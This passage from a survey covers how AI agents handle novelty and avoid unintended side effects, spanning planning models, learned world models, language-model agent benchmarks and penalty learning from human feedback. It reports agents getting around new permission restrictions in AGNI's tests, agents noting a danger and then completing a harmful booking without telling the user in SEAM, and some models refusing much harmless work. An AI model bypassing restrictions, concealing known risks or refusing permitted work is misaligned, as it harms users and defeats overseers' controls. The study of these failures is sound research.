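Changing the action descriptions doesn't help if the agent has no action that deals with the new object. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), for example, an agent has to turn on a light at the end of a row of squares. Its planning model covers moving left, moving right and switching on the light, but not the door that blocks the way. The agent has no skill for opening doors, although it could open this one with the right series of small movements. In *RAPid-Learn* (2022), an agent that gets stuck while following its plan learns a way forward by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. It then adds the result as a new action and plans again. The test environment resembles the game Minecraft.

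WorldCloner, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), learns a new model of the world when it encounters something novel. A neural network chooses its actions, and a set of rules predicts what each action will do. The agent follows the network as long as the rules predict correctly. When an outcome violates a rule, WorldCloner treats it as a sign of novelty, updates the rules, and uses them as a simulator to retrain the network. This reduces how often the agent has to experiment in the real environment.

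Both approaches can cause new side effects. If the learner in the door example earns a reward for reaching the other side, forcing the lock is as good as turning the handle, and better if it is quicker. The learner also makes all its failed attempts on a real door. WorldCloner needs fewer attempts, but its network learns from a simulator made of its own rules. If those rules have no variable for scratches on the door, retraining cannot teach the network to avoid scratching it.

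### SAIL-ON

Much of the work on novelty since 2019 came out of Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a program by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) asked teams to build software that generates novel situations and agents that can identify and respond to them. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which was co-written by someone who works at DARPA, reports that the program ran until 2023, with ten teams designing agents and six evaluating them. The evaluators kept their novelties secret from the designers. This avoided a common weakness of earlier studies, in which the people who built the agent also chose the novelties it would face.

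The program sorted novelties into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, a novel object could be a board with extra columns, and a novel event could be captured pieces returning to the game after a delay. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains plus a military one. The domains included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition.

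A trial begins with normal instances of a task, such as a series of games, and at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty without telling the agent. DARPA's *Program Metrics* sets out how they score the result. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change only after the change has happened, and as a false alarm if the agent reports one earlier. Another measure counts how many instances pass before a correct report. The rest compare performance with that of a conventional agent that has no way of adapting. Writing $P$ for performance, the two main ratios are

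$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{conventional, before}}},\qquad \text{OPTI}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}}+P_{\text{conventional, after}}}.$$

Suppose a conventional agent wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 30% afterwards, while an adaptive agent wins 60% afterwards. The adaptive agent's novelty reaction performance (NRP) is then 60/80 = 0.75, or three quarters of the conventional agent's original performance. Its overall performance task improvement (OPTI) is 60/(60 + 30) ≈ 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that adapting gave no advantage.

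After three major evaluations, Holder and colleagues concluded that how well an agent reacts to novelty doesn't directly depend on how accurately it detects the novelty. Some agents were robust because their way of doing the task didn't depend on whatever had changed. Identifying the type of novelty didn't help agents much either.

This is good news for task performance but bad news for side effects. A car that mistakes ambulances for vans and still reaches its destination on time is robust in SAIL-ON's sense. If ambulances were the novelty, its NRP would be close to 1, and only the detection measures would show a problem. None of the program's measures counts harm unless it lowers the task score, which in Monopoly or Angry Birds means losing the game.

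*NovPhy* (2023) also tests detection and adaptation, with 40 novelty scenarios in a physics game like Angry Birds and human scores for comparison. Its seven learning agents are told when a novelty appears, so their results measure adaptation but not detection.

### Changed computers in 2026

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, test how agents built from large language models handle novelty when they work by typing commands on a computer. Their program, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has solved and finds something the solution relied on, such as a writable directory or a particular version of a tool. It then changes the environment so that this no longer holds, but leaves the instructions and the test for success the same. AGNI keeps the new version only if the old solution fails and an adapted one works.

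The table gives the share of tasks solved on one attempt, before and after the change.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% → 53.4% | 97.0% → 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% → 37.6% | 93.2% → 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% → 39.8% | 88.8% → 79.7% |

Every model did worse after the change, and the models that did best on the original tasks did not always adapt best. On the first set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 15.1 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost 22.5. GPT-5.5's scores are probably inflated, because AGNI used that model to create the changes and kept only those GPT-5.5 could solve at least once. The models recovered a substantial part of the loss when the instructions disclosed the change. But weaker agents often noticed evidence of the change and still repeated the failed approach or gave up early.

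The study defines adaptation as completing the original task under the changed conditions, by any route. In its example, a directory has become read-only, and one acceptable response is to restore write access and carry on. This does no harm in the test. On a real computer, an administrator may have locked the directory to protect the records in it, and the agent that adapts best would then remove that protection. One of AGNI's four categories of novelty consists of changes to what the agent may do, so the test rewards agents for getting around new restrictions whenever the task allows it. AGNI rejects changed tasks in which it detects the solver cheating the success test, but an agent can pass the test without cheating and still damage something outside it.

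Neither SAIL-ON nor AGNI scores harm separately. AGNI could add such a score with fairly little work. Each task usually runs in a sealed copy of a computer, so a program could compare the files and permissions unrelated to the task before and after each run, and report what the agent changed along with whether it succeeded.

### Which damage raises an alarm?

An agent detects novelty when an observation contradicts a prediction, so whether the rug robot would notice the dirt depends on what its model and sensors cover.

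| What the robot has | Does dirtying the rug raise an alarm? | Does the robot go around next time? |
|---|---|---|
| No feature for dirt | No | No |
| The feature and a wrong prediction that the rug stays clean, but no sensor for dirt | No | No |
| The same feature and prediction, with a sensor | Yes, once the rug is dirty | Only if dirt has a cost |
| The feature, a sensor and a correct prediction, but no cost | No, because the prediction is right | No |

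The alarm works in only one case, and even then it comes after the damage. Goalie would have to ruin a rug to learn that oil drips. Repairing the model also corrects only the agent's predictions. The agent still wouldn't know what people mind, because seeing a dirty rug doesn't contradict a penalty of zero for dirtying it. The owner's complaint would, but only if the agent could receive it.

An agent that monitored more of its surroundings would detect more damage but also raise more false alarms. A robot that checked every visible object against its predictions, for example, would raise an alarm each time someone moved a chair. Systems like Dora avoid this by considering only surprises that affect the task, so they also miss damage that doesn't affect it.

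### Actions the agent doesn't know it has

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) formally models an agent that is aware of only some of its possible actions. One example is a humanoid robot with more than 20 independent joint movements. Its designers can program it to walk on level ground, but they cannot list every useful sequence of movements. The model adds an "explore" action to an ordinary MDP, and taking it may reveal one new action. The function $D(j,t)$ gives the probability that the $t$-th exploration in a state reveals a new action, if $j$ actions are still undiscovered there and the earlier attempts found nothing.

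Suppose there is one action left to find, and the chance of finding it falls quickly, with $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$. The probability of having found nothing after $t$ attempts is then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\Big)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

The probability that the agent has found nothing is 75% after one attempt and about 55% after ten, and it never falls below 50%, so even an agent that explores forever has at best an even chance of learning the action. With a constant 10% chance of discovery per attempt, that probability is about 0.003% after 100 attempts.

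Halpern and colleagues prove that this difference is decisive in general. If the values of $D(1,t)$ add up to a finite total, and no attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal reward for an agent that lacks a valuable action. If the total is infinite, their URMAX algorithm can. It explores in each state until the values of $D(1,t)$ add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With the rug room's ten states and a $\delta$ of 5%, this threshold is about 6.7. The robot would need 67 attempts in each square if the chance of success stayed at 10%, and about 1,200 if it fell as $1/(t+1)$.

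The theory assumes that exploring never changes the state, so an attempt may take time or reduce reward but can't cause damage. This assumption fits one of the theory's examples, a chess player who explores by thinking, but not a robot that discovers what its arm can do by swinging it.

Once URMAX discovers an action, it assumes that the action earns the highest possible reward until it has tried it a set number of times. For the rug room, with rewards of at most 1, a planning horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof requires about $(4\times10\times10/0.1)^3$, or 64 billion, tries of each action in each square. Nobody would run the algorithm with that setting, but with a smaller number it would still make the same assumption about unfamiliar actions, so a robot that discovered it could throw the box would throw it repeatedly from every square.

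Halpern and colleagues study an agent that knows there are actions it is unaware of. An agent that doesn't know this, they say, can ignore those actions because they play no part in its decisions. That is harmless if the agent does well enough without them, but the safe action may be one it doesn't know about. If the rug covers the whole floor, a robot that can only push the box will dirty it unless it finds out how to lift the box. URMAX might well discover lifting, but it would then compare the two actions by reward, and the robot would go back to pushing if lifting took longer.

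## Do learned models and language models have the same gaps?

Most of the agents described so far started from a model that a person wrote. An agent can also learn its model from recorded experience. If its camera recorded the rug, the data include the dirt, even if no designer thought about it. Whether the learned model includes the dirt depends on what engineers train the model to predict.

### Predicting only what affects reward

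Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. A planner that works with values uses its model only to compute updates like the one in the Bellman equation. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a number, the update is

$$U_\pi v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

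The designer chooses a set of policies, $\Pi$, and a set of functions, $\mathcal V$. Two models are value equivalent if their updates agree for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal V$. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true model, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left. The designer's choice of functions therefore affects how much a learned model must get right, and the obvious choice is the values that arise in the task.

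Suppose the rug room's state includes whether the rug is clean. There are then 20 states and four pushes, which make 80 state-action pairs. Let $\Pi$ contain the four policies that always push in one direction, and let $\mathcal V$ contain every function that depends only on the box's square. This includes all the task's value functions, because no cost depends on dirt. A value-equivalent model must then put the box on the right square every time. But for each of the 80 pairs, it can give the rug any probability of being clean afterwards, so a model in which pushing a box cleans the rug is also value-equivalent. If someone thinks to add one more function to $\mathcal V$, equal to 1 when the rug is clean and 0 when it is dirty, the model must get all 80 probabilities right.

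Grimm and colleagues compared this kind of learning with the usual kind, which fits a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They prove that the usual method can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In tests on a small maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, the value-equivalent models also led to better policies, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. So a designer who has limited model capacity and measures only reward has good reason to prefer the model that leaves out the dirt.

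MuZero, the game-playing system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is a well-known example of planning with a learned model. It converts what it observes into a list of numbers called the latent state. One learned function predicts the next latent state and the reward for each possible action, and another predicts the value of a latent state and which moves are promising. MuZero uses these functions to search ahead before it acts. During training, it replays a stretch of recorded play in the learned model and compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with the record, but it never compares the latent state with the next screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition model has no explicit target, so it can predict value correctly even when it is wrong about observations.

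This did no harm in chess or Go, where everything that matters affects the result. A household robot built the same way would be harder to fix than the robot with the hand-written model. Its designer could not add a penalty for a dirty rug, because the numbers in the latent state are unlabeled and none of them has to represent dirt.

The learned model may also be unreliable about safer alternatives. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three games and compared the models' predictions of future reward with what happened in the games. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search favors moves that its learned policy already recommends, where the model is more accurate, and this limits the damage to its play. But a robot that has always crossed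 the rug has little experience of the upper row, so its estimate for the detour could be poor when its owner asks for one.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness of MuZero-type training objectives, which is that, as normally used, they do not always recover the correct model and value function. The paper's corrections address this, but even a perfectly corrected model would still not need to represent the rug.

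### Predicting the whole picture

Other agents, such as those in the Dreamer family, learn a model by training its latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the whole camera image. *TaskSense* (2026) points out that this encourages the model to keep information from all over the image, whether or not it is relevant for control. That is an advantage for avoiding side effects, because the model has a reason to represent objects that don't matter to the task, such as a rug.

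A model that spends its capacity on moving backgrounds controls the robot less well, so engineers have reason to see this as a defect. *TaskSense* therefore introduces task relevance before the image reaches the latent state. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) trains the latent state to predict features of future images instead of redrawing them. That latent state might still record a lasting stain, since the stain helps to predict later images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a general shift from modeling appearance to modeling the task-relevant state. If "relevant" means relevant to reward, this shift reopens the gap that full prediction had partly closed.

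Predicting the full image also leaves gaps. A camera doesn't record whether the neighbor is asleep. Small objects also have little effect on training when the objective is average error over all pixels. A vase that covers 50 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image makes up only 0.5% of that average, however valuable it is. And if a push topples the vase one time in ten, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a blend of 90% standing vase and 10% fallen vase, which matches neither outcome.

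*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) traces this blurring through many earlier models and shows a related failure. In one retrained model's predicted video of a robot arm moving an object, the object disappeared while the arm was carrying it and reappeared only in the basket. The start and end of the prediction looked right, but a planner using it could not have predicted the object hitting anything on the way.

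*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) tests which visual details several models keep in their latent states. The researchers froze each model and trained a separate program to reconstruct the camera images from those states. The reconstructions from two models showed the broad layout but distorted or blurred parts of the robot and the objects, even with a larger program. Those from the third model, which the paper proposes, showed the gripper, mug and plate more accurately. The poorly reconstructed details may still be in the latent states, but they are hard to extract, which would also make it hard to penalize a broken mug.

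A third kind of learned model sits between these two. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, start from a set of skills, such as walking to another part of a maze. Their condition for an abstraction $\phi$ is that the abstract state predicts the result of each skill $a$ as well as the full state does:

$$T(s,a,s')=T(\phi(s),a,s').$$

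The condition leaves out the reward so that one model can be reused for many tasks. Taken literally, it requires the abstraction to keep a lot of information. In the pump example, the abstraction would have to record whether anyone lives next door, because that fact helps predict the next state even though the pump doesn't affect it.

In practice, they train the abstraction to keep as much information about the next state as it can, but some is lost. The loss is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no fact carries at most one bit, so whether a neighbor is asleep counts for no more than whether a lamp is on. They tested the model on navigation tasks, which show that planning with it works but not which incidental facts the abstraction keeps.

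### Models that people can read

Some methods learn action descriptions with named preconditions and effects, like those of classical planning, rather than unlabeled numbers. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that such models present both a risk and an opportunity.

Learned models may make people more likely to give incomplete goals. A plausible reason is that someone who writes twenty action descriptions by hand knows what each action changes, and can add a clean rug to the goal if the plan might dirty it, while someone who receives a learned model with thousands of facts has no such overview. The learned model could also help, because its facts may include the ones that matter. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change the plan causes that the goal did not ask for, so a program can find every side effect that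 the model represents before the agent moves. In their example, a truck drives to a factory and leaves oil in every place it touches, which animals can then no longer visit. If the model has a fact for oil, the program can find the whole trail in the plan.

This works only if both the vocabulary and the effects are right, since the program would miss any effect that the action descriptions leave out.

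The same test applies when a language model writes the action descriptions from a plain-language account of the task. Because it has learned from text about spills and scratches, it may list effects that a hurried designer would forget, but it may also omit some. A program can detect a badly formed description, and if a precondition is missing, the action will fail when the agent tries it too early. A missing effect on something outside the goal causes neither problem, so these checks do not catch it.

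Suppose a generated model should contain 200 effects, 100 of which matter to the test problems, and it is missing five from each half. Solving the test problems could expose the five missing effects that matter to them. Once those were added, the model would pass every test but still lack the other five. It would be better to compare the whole room before and after each action, as Goalie does, or to ask the language model to mark the effects it is unsure of as possible.

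### Agents that plan in text

Many current agents have no separate planning model. A language model reads an instruction, chooses a next step with or without writing it out, and operates a computer through its screen or through software tools. People increasingly give these agents everyday tasks, and the agents can cause unintended damage while doing them.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 570 cases that each require a long series of tool calls. Four of its nine types of risk involve well-meaning users, and the rest involve hostile ones. In one benign case, the agent must book theater tickets for "the product leads" with the card used last time, but the product leads aren't identified and there are several saved cards. The agent passes if it completes the task with suitable precautions or stops to ask. Language models generated the cases and the simulated tools,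 and people reviewed them.

The table gives the share of runs without a safety violation among those that the evaluator could judge.

| Type of mistake | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Doing subtasks in a harmful order | 28.67% | 61.82% |
| Following the instruction too literally | 37.97% | 70.97% |
| Guessing details the user left out | 7.35% | 26.47% |
| Wasting time or money | 40.87% | 95.52% |

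The average over the four types was 28.72%, slightly worse than the 32.19% for hostile users. Guessing was the worst of all nine types. It resembles the closed-world assumption because the agent fills in an unknown fact and then plans as if it were known. Wasted time and money, by contrast, are poor results on the task itself rather than side effects.

These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in daily use, because the reviewers removed cases they thought too easy. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Another language model judged the runs, though it agreed with human annotators on 202 of the 210 runs where the annotators agreed with each other. Individual scores varied widely, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet safe in 5.88% of the guessing cases in the main test and in 60% when the researchers reran ten selected ones. Telling agents to pause for confirmation when a request was ambiguous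 brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

Newer tests of coding agents check for damage by running a program instead of asking a judge. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) alters existing programming tasks and adds a test for harm to each task's original correctness test. It counts the runs that pass the correctness test but fail the harm test, a score that AGNI's changed computers lacked. The paper also describes OverEager-Bench, which looks for actions outside the scope of a harmless request, and ClashBench, which checks whether an agent finishes its job by disrupting one already running. Because VeriHarm-Bench bases its alterations on what the agent did in earlier runs, its rates too would show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

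### Naming a harm and causing it anyway

A language model is trained on text about far more hazards than any designer could list, so it may well have the information that the rug robot lacked. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tests whether agents use such information. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session is listed on a different page as being in a 40 °C hot tub. No page mentions the conflict.

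They wrote 150 such rules and turned them into 600 scenarios. Each scenario also has a harmless version, in which, for example, the water is at 32 °C, and a version in which the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. The website's log records whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking. Two human annotators judged a sample of 36 rules and would not have confirmed any of the harmful bookings.

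| Agent | Caused the harm | Caused it when the user stated the danger | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
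| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

"Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The two companies' proprietary models caused far less harm than the others but completed less of the harmless work. At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol mostly ran out of steps, so its low rate is weak evidence that it is cautious.

To avoid a harm, a planner has to represent the relevant feature, predict the outcome and assign it a penalty. The SEAM results include failures at each of these steps. In a separate set of tasks, the relevant fact about the person was in an email that nothing in the task pointed to. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened the email and caused the harm in 98.7% of runs. With thinking, it opened the email in 6% of runs and caused the harm in 92.7%. Only one of the nine runs that opened the email ended in harm. As in the ambulance example,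 the agent lacked a relevant fact, but here it could have looked it up.

In the main tasks, the agents nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact. But with thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash confirmed without first mentioning that fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With thinking turned off, the models said to stop in 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also in 38–44% of the matching harmless tasks, so they often did not work out what followed from the facts they had read.

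With thinking, the models answered much better, saying "stop" in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and in only 9–15% of the twins. Yet when the same models acted on those pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of the ones they carried out. In many runs, the agent wrote down the conflict while it worked. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking without telling the user about the danger. A planner with an explicit model and a penalty for the harm could not ignore a harm it had predicted, because the penalty would automatically count when it compared plans.

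Some of the neglect happens simply because the agent no longer has the relevant fact. Most agents in the test received the current screenshot, the previous two and their own earlier messages, but not their earlier reasoning, so a fact from an email several screens back was missing at the final click unless the agent had put it in a message. The researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the last page and asked whether to go ahead. Its answer was to stop in 29–45% of the harmful tasks if the fact was on the website, but in only 2–14% if the fact had come from the email. This part of the problem is a missing feature, and better memory might fix it.

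The neglect is also not specific to safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with spending limits that also appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exceeded them in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with it. The tests used only generated websites and English, and most agents ran each task once. Written reasoning may also not reflect what drives an action, so the strongest evidence that agents act against their own judgment comes from the separate questions.

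### No state space to inspect

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer as a planning problem to study how agents can undo damage. The states are the possible conditions of the machine, including its files and running programs, and the actions are clicks and keystrokes. A transition function gives the result of each action. The paper assumes that an outside classifier labels every state as harmful or safe, so it does not address what the agent failed to foresee.

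The description comes from the researchers, though, not from the agent. A designer can search the rug robot's model for a feature that records dirt. A language-model agent has no list of features to search, and whether it takes a fact into account can depend on where the fact appears. With thinking enabled, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused the harm in 16.4% of runs when the warning was in an email on screen and in 2.2% when the same sentence was in the user's instruction.

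The definition of a blind spot still applies if we count all the text and images the agent receives at a given moment as its observation. Two bookings that look identical at the final click, one safe and one harmful, form a blind spot in the original sense. If the fact that separates them is still in view, choosing the same action for both is a failure to use the information, and a new sensor would not help. Comparing harmful cases with their harmless twins, as SEAM does, can reveal such failures one fact at a time, but only for facts that somebody thought to vary.

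Repairs to a text agent are also less dependable than repairs to a written model. Correcting the push action in a written model changes every plan that uses it. The nearest equivalent for a text agent is adding a sentence to its instructions. An instruction to check the screen for anything that made an action unsafe lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate of harm with thinking from 50.0% to 28.3%. Stating the specific danger lowered it to 2.1%, but a user who could do that would already know to avoid the action.

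## Can people teach an agent what its model omits?

A rug's owner notices on the first day that a robot is dirtying it, even though the robot's designer never considered that harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues built their 2022 method on this kind of knowledge. The robot keeps its planning model unchanged and learns from people a penalty for each action in each state.

### From feedback to a new plan

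The agent first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions that received no feedback, using features of the state such as the floor surface. Finally, the agent plans again with two objectives in a fixed order of priority. It considers only policies whose task cost is within an agreed margin, called the slack, of the lowest possible cost, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

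Suppose the robot's state in the rug room includes the surface of each square. The owner gives a penalty of 10 for a few pushes over the rug and 0 for a few over bare boards. The forest learns to predict a penalty for pushing on any rug square, including those in rooms the robot has never entered. The robot then takes the detour if the slack is at least two pushes, and otherwise still crosses the rug.

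Because the objectives are separate, a mistake in the learned penalties can't damage the parts of the task model that are already correct. It also means the owner only has to say how many extra pushes she will accept, rather than decide how many pushes a clean rug is worth.

### What different kinds of feedback teach

In a random query, the agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person gives the exact penalty. This kind of answer is the most informative but the least realistic, because few people can assign a number to an action they have to imagine out of context.

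Approval is easier to give. The agent again picks a state and an action at random, but the person only approves or disapproves. The agent records a penalty of 0 for an approved action and a fixed penalty for a disapproved one. The researchers set this fixed penalty to the largest in the problem. A strict person disapproves of every action with a side effect, while a lenient one disapproves only of those with a severe side effect.

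Suppose every route crosses either a doormat, with a penalty of 5, or an heirloom rug, with a penalty of 10. After strict approval, the robot records 10 for both and takes the shorter route, which may be the one over the heirloom. After lenient approval, it records 0 for the doormat and avoids the heirloom. But it would also cross the doormat when a route that avoids both was available.

The agent can also learn from corrections and demonstrations, as the car trained without ambulances did. After a correction, the agent assumes that every action except the one the person chose is harmful, so it also penalizes some harmless actions.

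An agent that learns by exploring does not need a person to watch it. It tries actions, receives a penalty after each one, and then plans with what it has learned. The researchers compared agents that took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed their original policy. These agents explored in a simulator, because a robot exploring in a real room would dirty the real rug. The simulator must already include the rug and its penalty, so someone has to know about them beforehand.

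### Tests on box-pushing and driving

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares, using programs in place of people. There were five box-pushing problems and five driving problems. Pushing the box over a surface carried a penalty of 10, 5 or 0, depending on the type of surface. In the driving problems, each move cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The results are averages over 100 trials, with up to 7,000 queries.

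Corrections needed the fewest samples, because the person both points out a bad action and supplies a better one. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the side effects within 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm.

Demonstrations didn't always reduce the harm, even when the agent saw more of them. They cover only the demonstrator's route and contain few examples of harmful actions. That route may also be longer than the slack allows. Still, an agent with demonstrations did better than one with no feedback.

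All three kinds of exploration worked after a reasonable number of episodes. The agents mostly visited states close to their original route, but this was often sufficient because they have to pass through those states to do their task.

When every route crossed a harmful surface, strict approval fell behind the other methods because it doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

The researchers also compared their method with relative reachability, an approach by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. The agent maximizes its task reward minus $\beta$ times the size of the change it causes, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The original method requires knowledge these agents lacked, such as how their actions change the rug, so the researchers calculated the size of the change from the penalties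 learned through random queries. They set $\beta$ to 0.8, the value that worked best in training.

This version did poorly however many queries it had. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes matched an agent that knew all the penalties from the start. The test therefore shows that the adapted version is sensitive to errors in the learned penalties, but it provides little evidence about relative reachability in its original form.

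Learning a penalty is also easier in these problems than it would be in a real home. In box-pushing, the penalty depends only on whether the robot is pushing the box and which of three surfaces it is on, so there are six combinations. In driving, it depends on speed, puddles and pedestrians, so there are eight. Five hundred answers are plenty for so few combinations, so the tests give little evidence of how well a learned penalty would carry over to a house with hundreds of objects.

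### When the state lacks the feature

The agents don't need to know about surfaces, puddles or pedestrians to do their tasks, so a model built only for the task would probably leave these features out. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments without them, so the box-pushing agent no longer knew the surface type and the driving agent had information only about its speed. Both agents became worse at avoiding side effects because they now received different penalties for actions that looked the same to them. For example, the box-pushing agent couldn't distinguish a push that dirtied the rug from one that did no harm.

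This can go badly wrong in the rug room. Suppose a push from either of the two rug squares carries a penalty of 10, and the robot asks about all 40 combinations of its ten squares and four pushes. It receives a penalty of 10 for 8 of them and 0 for the other 32. If it knows only that it is pushing, it learns the average penalty of 2 for every push. It then predicts a total penalty of 8 for the direct route and 12 for the detour, although the real penalties are 20 and 0. The second objective now also favors crossing the rug, so more slack doesn't help.

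For the driving agent, the same problem causes either harm or needless caution. Suppose a trip of 20 squares includes two puddles. The trip costs 20 if the car drives fast all the way and 22 if it slows down only for the puddles. A car that can't see puddles learns only that driving fast is somewhat bad. With a slack of 2, it can slow down on two squares but can't tell which two. With a slack of 20, it drives slowly all the way, which prevents splashing but doubles the cost of the trip.

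Feedback can make up for a missing outcome and penalty, because the person judges a result that the model doesn't predict. It can't make up for a missing feature, because the agent can't distinguish the situations where the penalty applies from those where it doesn't. With 7,000 answers instead of 500, the agent would only have a more precise average over those situations. Feedback can therefore spare designers from having to predict every harm, but they still have to include the features on which harm depends or give the agent a way to acquire them.

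### Harm that depends on the whole trip

An agent can work out some missing features from its own past actions, without a new sensor. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passenger who tolerates an occasional splash but not frequent ones.

A fixed penalty per splash can't express this. Suppose one splash per trip is fine, but two deserve a penalty of 10. The penalty per splash would have to be 0 in the first case and 5 in the second.

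Srivastava and colleagues add a finite state controller, which has a fixed number of nodes and can move to a different one after each step. In the splash example, three nodes are enough to represent no splashes, one splash, and two or more. The planner's state combines the car's own state with the controller's current node, so it includes whether the next splash would be the harmful one.

The learning program builds the controller from records of whole trips, each labeled as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, without being given meanings for the nodes. It first guesses the probabilities of moving between nodes. It then uses them to estimate which nodes each trip passed through, updates the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeats. The planner then looks for the policy with the best task reward that stays within the slack and within a limit on how often each type of harm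 may occur.

In the box-pushing test, harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. In the driving test, harm was mild if the car drove fast through puddles for more than 25% of its route and severe if it did so near pedestrians. The controllers learned from 75 box-pushing trips and 300 driving trips. The table shows how often they classified new trips correctly.

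| Nodes in the controller | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The original policies caused severe harm in 95% of simulated box-pushing runs and in all driving runs. With a controller, the driving agent caused no harm at any of the three slack levels (15%, 20% and 25% of the task's value). The box-pushing agent caused none at 20% and 25%, but the planner found no solution at 15%. The 2022 method still caused side effects in at least 94% of runs with learned penalties and in at least 97% with a perfect model of immediate harm.

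This comparison exaggerates the value of memory, because the 2022 method did about as badly on harms that follow from a single action. That method divides the slack into an allowance for each step, which was too small to allow wrapping the box in a protective sheet. The 2023 tests also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, which makes the allowance per step one-fifth as large for the same total slack.

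The controller gives the agent memory but doesn't let it detect anything new, so a car that can't detect puddles still can't count its splashes. After each step, the controller receives a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car was going fast and whether it was in a puddle near pedestrians. The researchers assume that someone supplies the function that extracts these facts from the state. Memory also adds computation, since a controller with eight nodes multiplies the number of states by eight, the same increase as adding three yes-or-no features.

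### Choosing what to ask

Much of the recent research aims to get more out of each question. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose both the states it asks about and the kind of feedback it requests. It groups states with similar features and asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then requests the kind of feedback $f$ with the highest score:

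$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f}}$$

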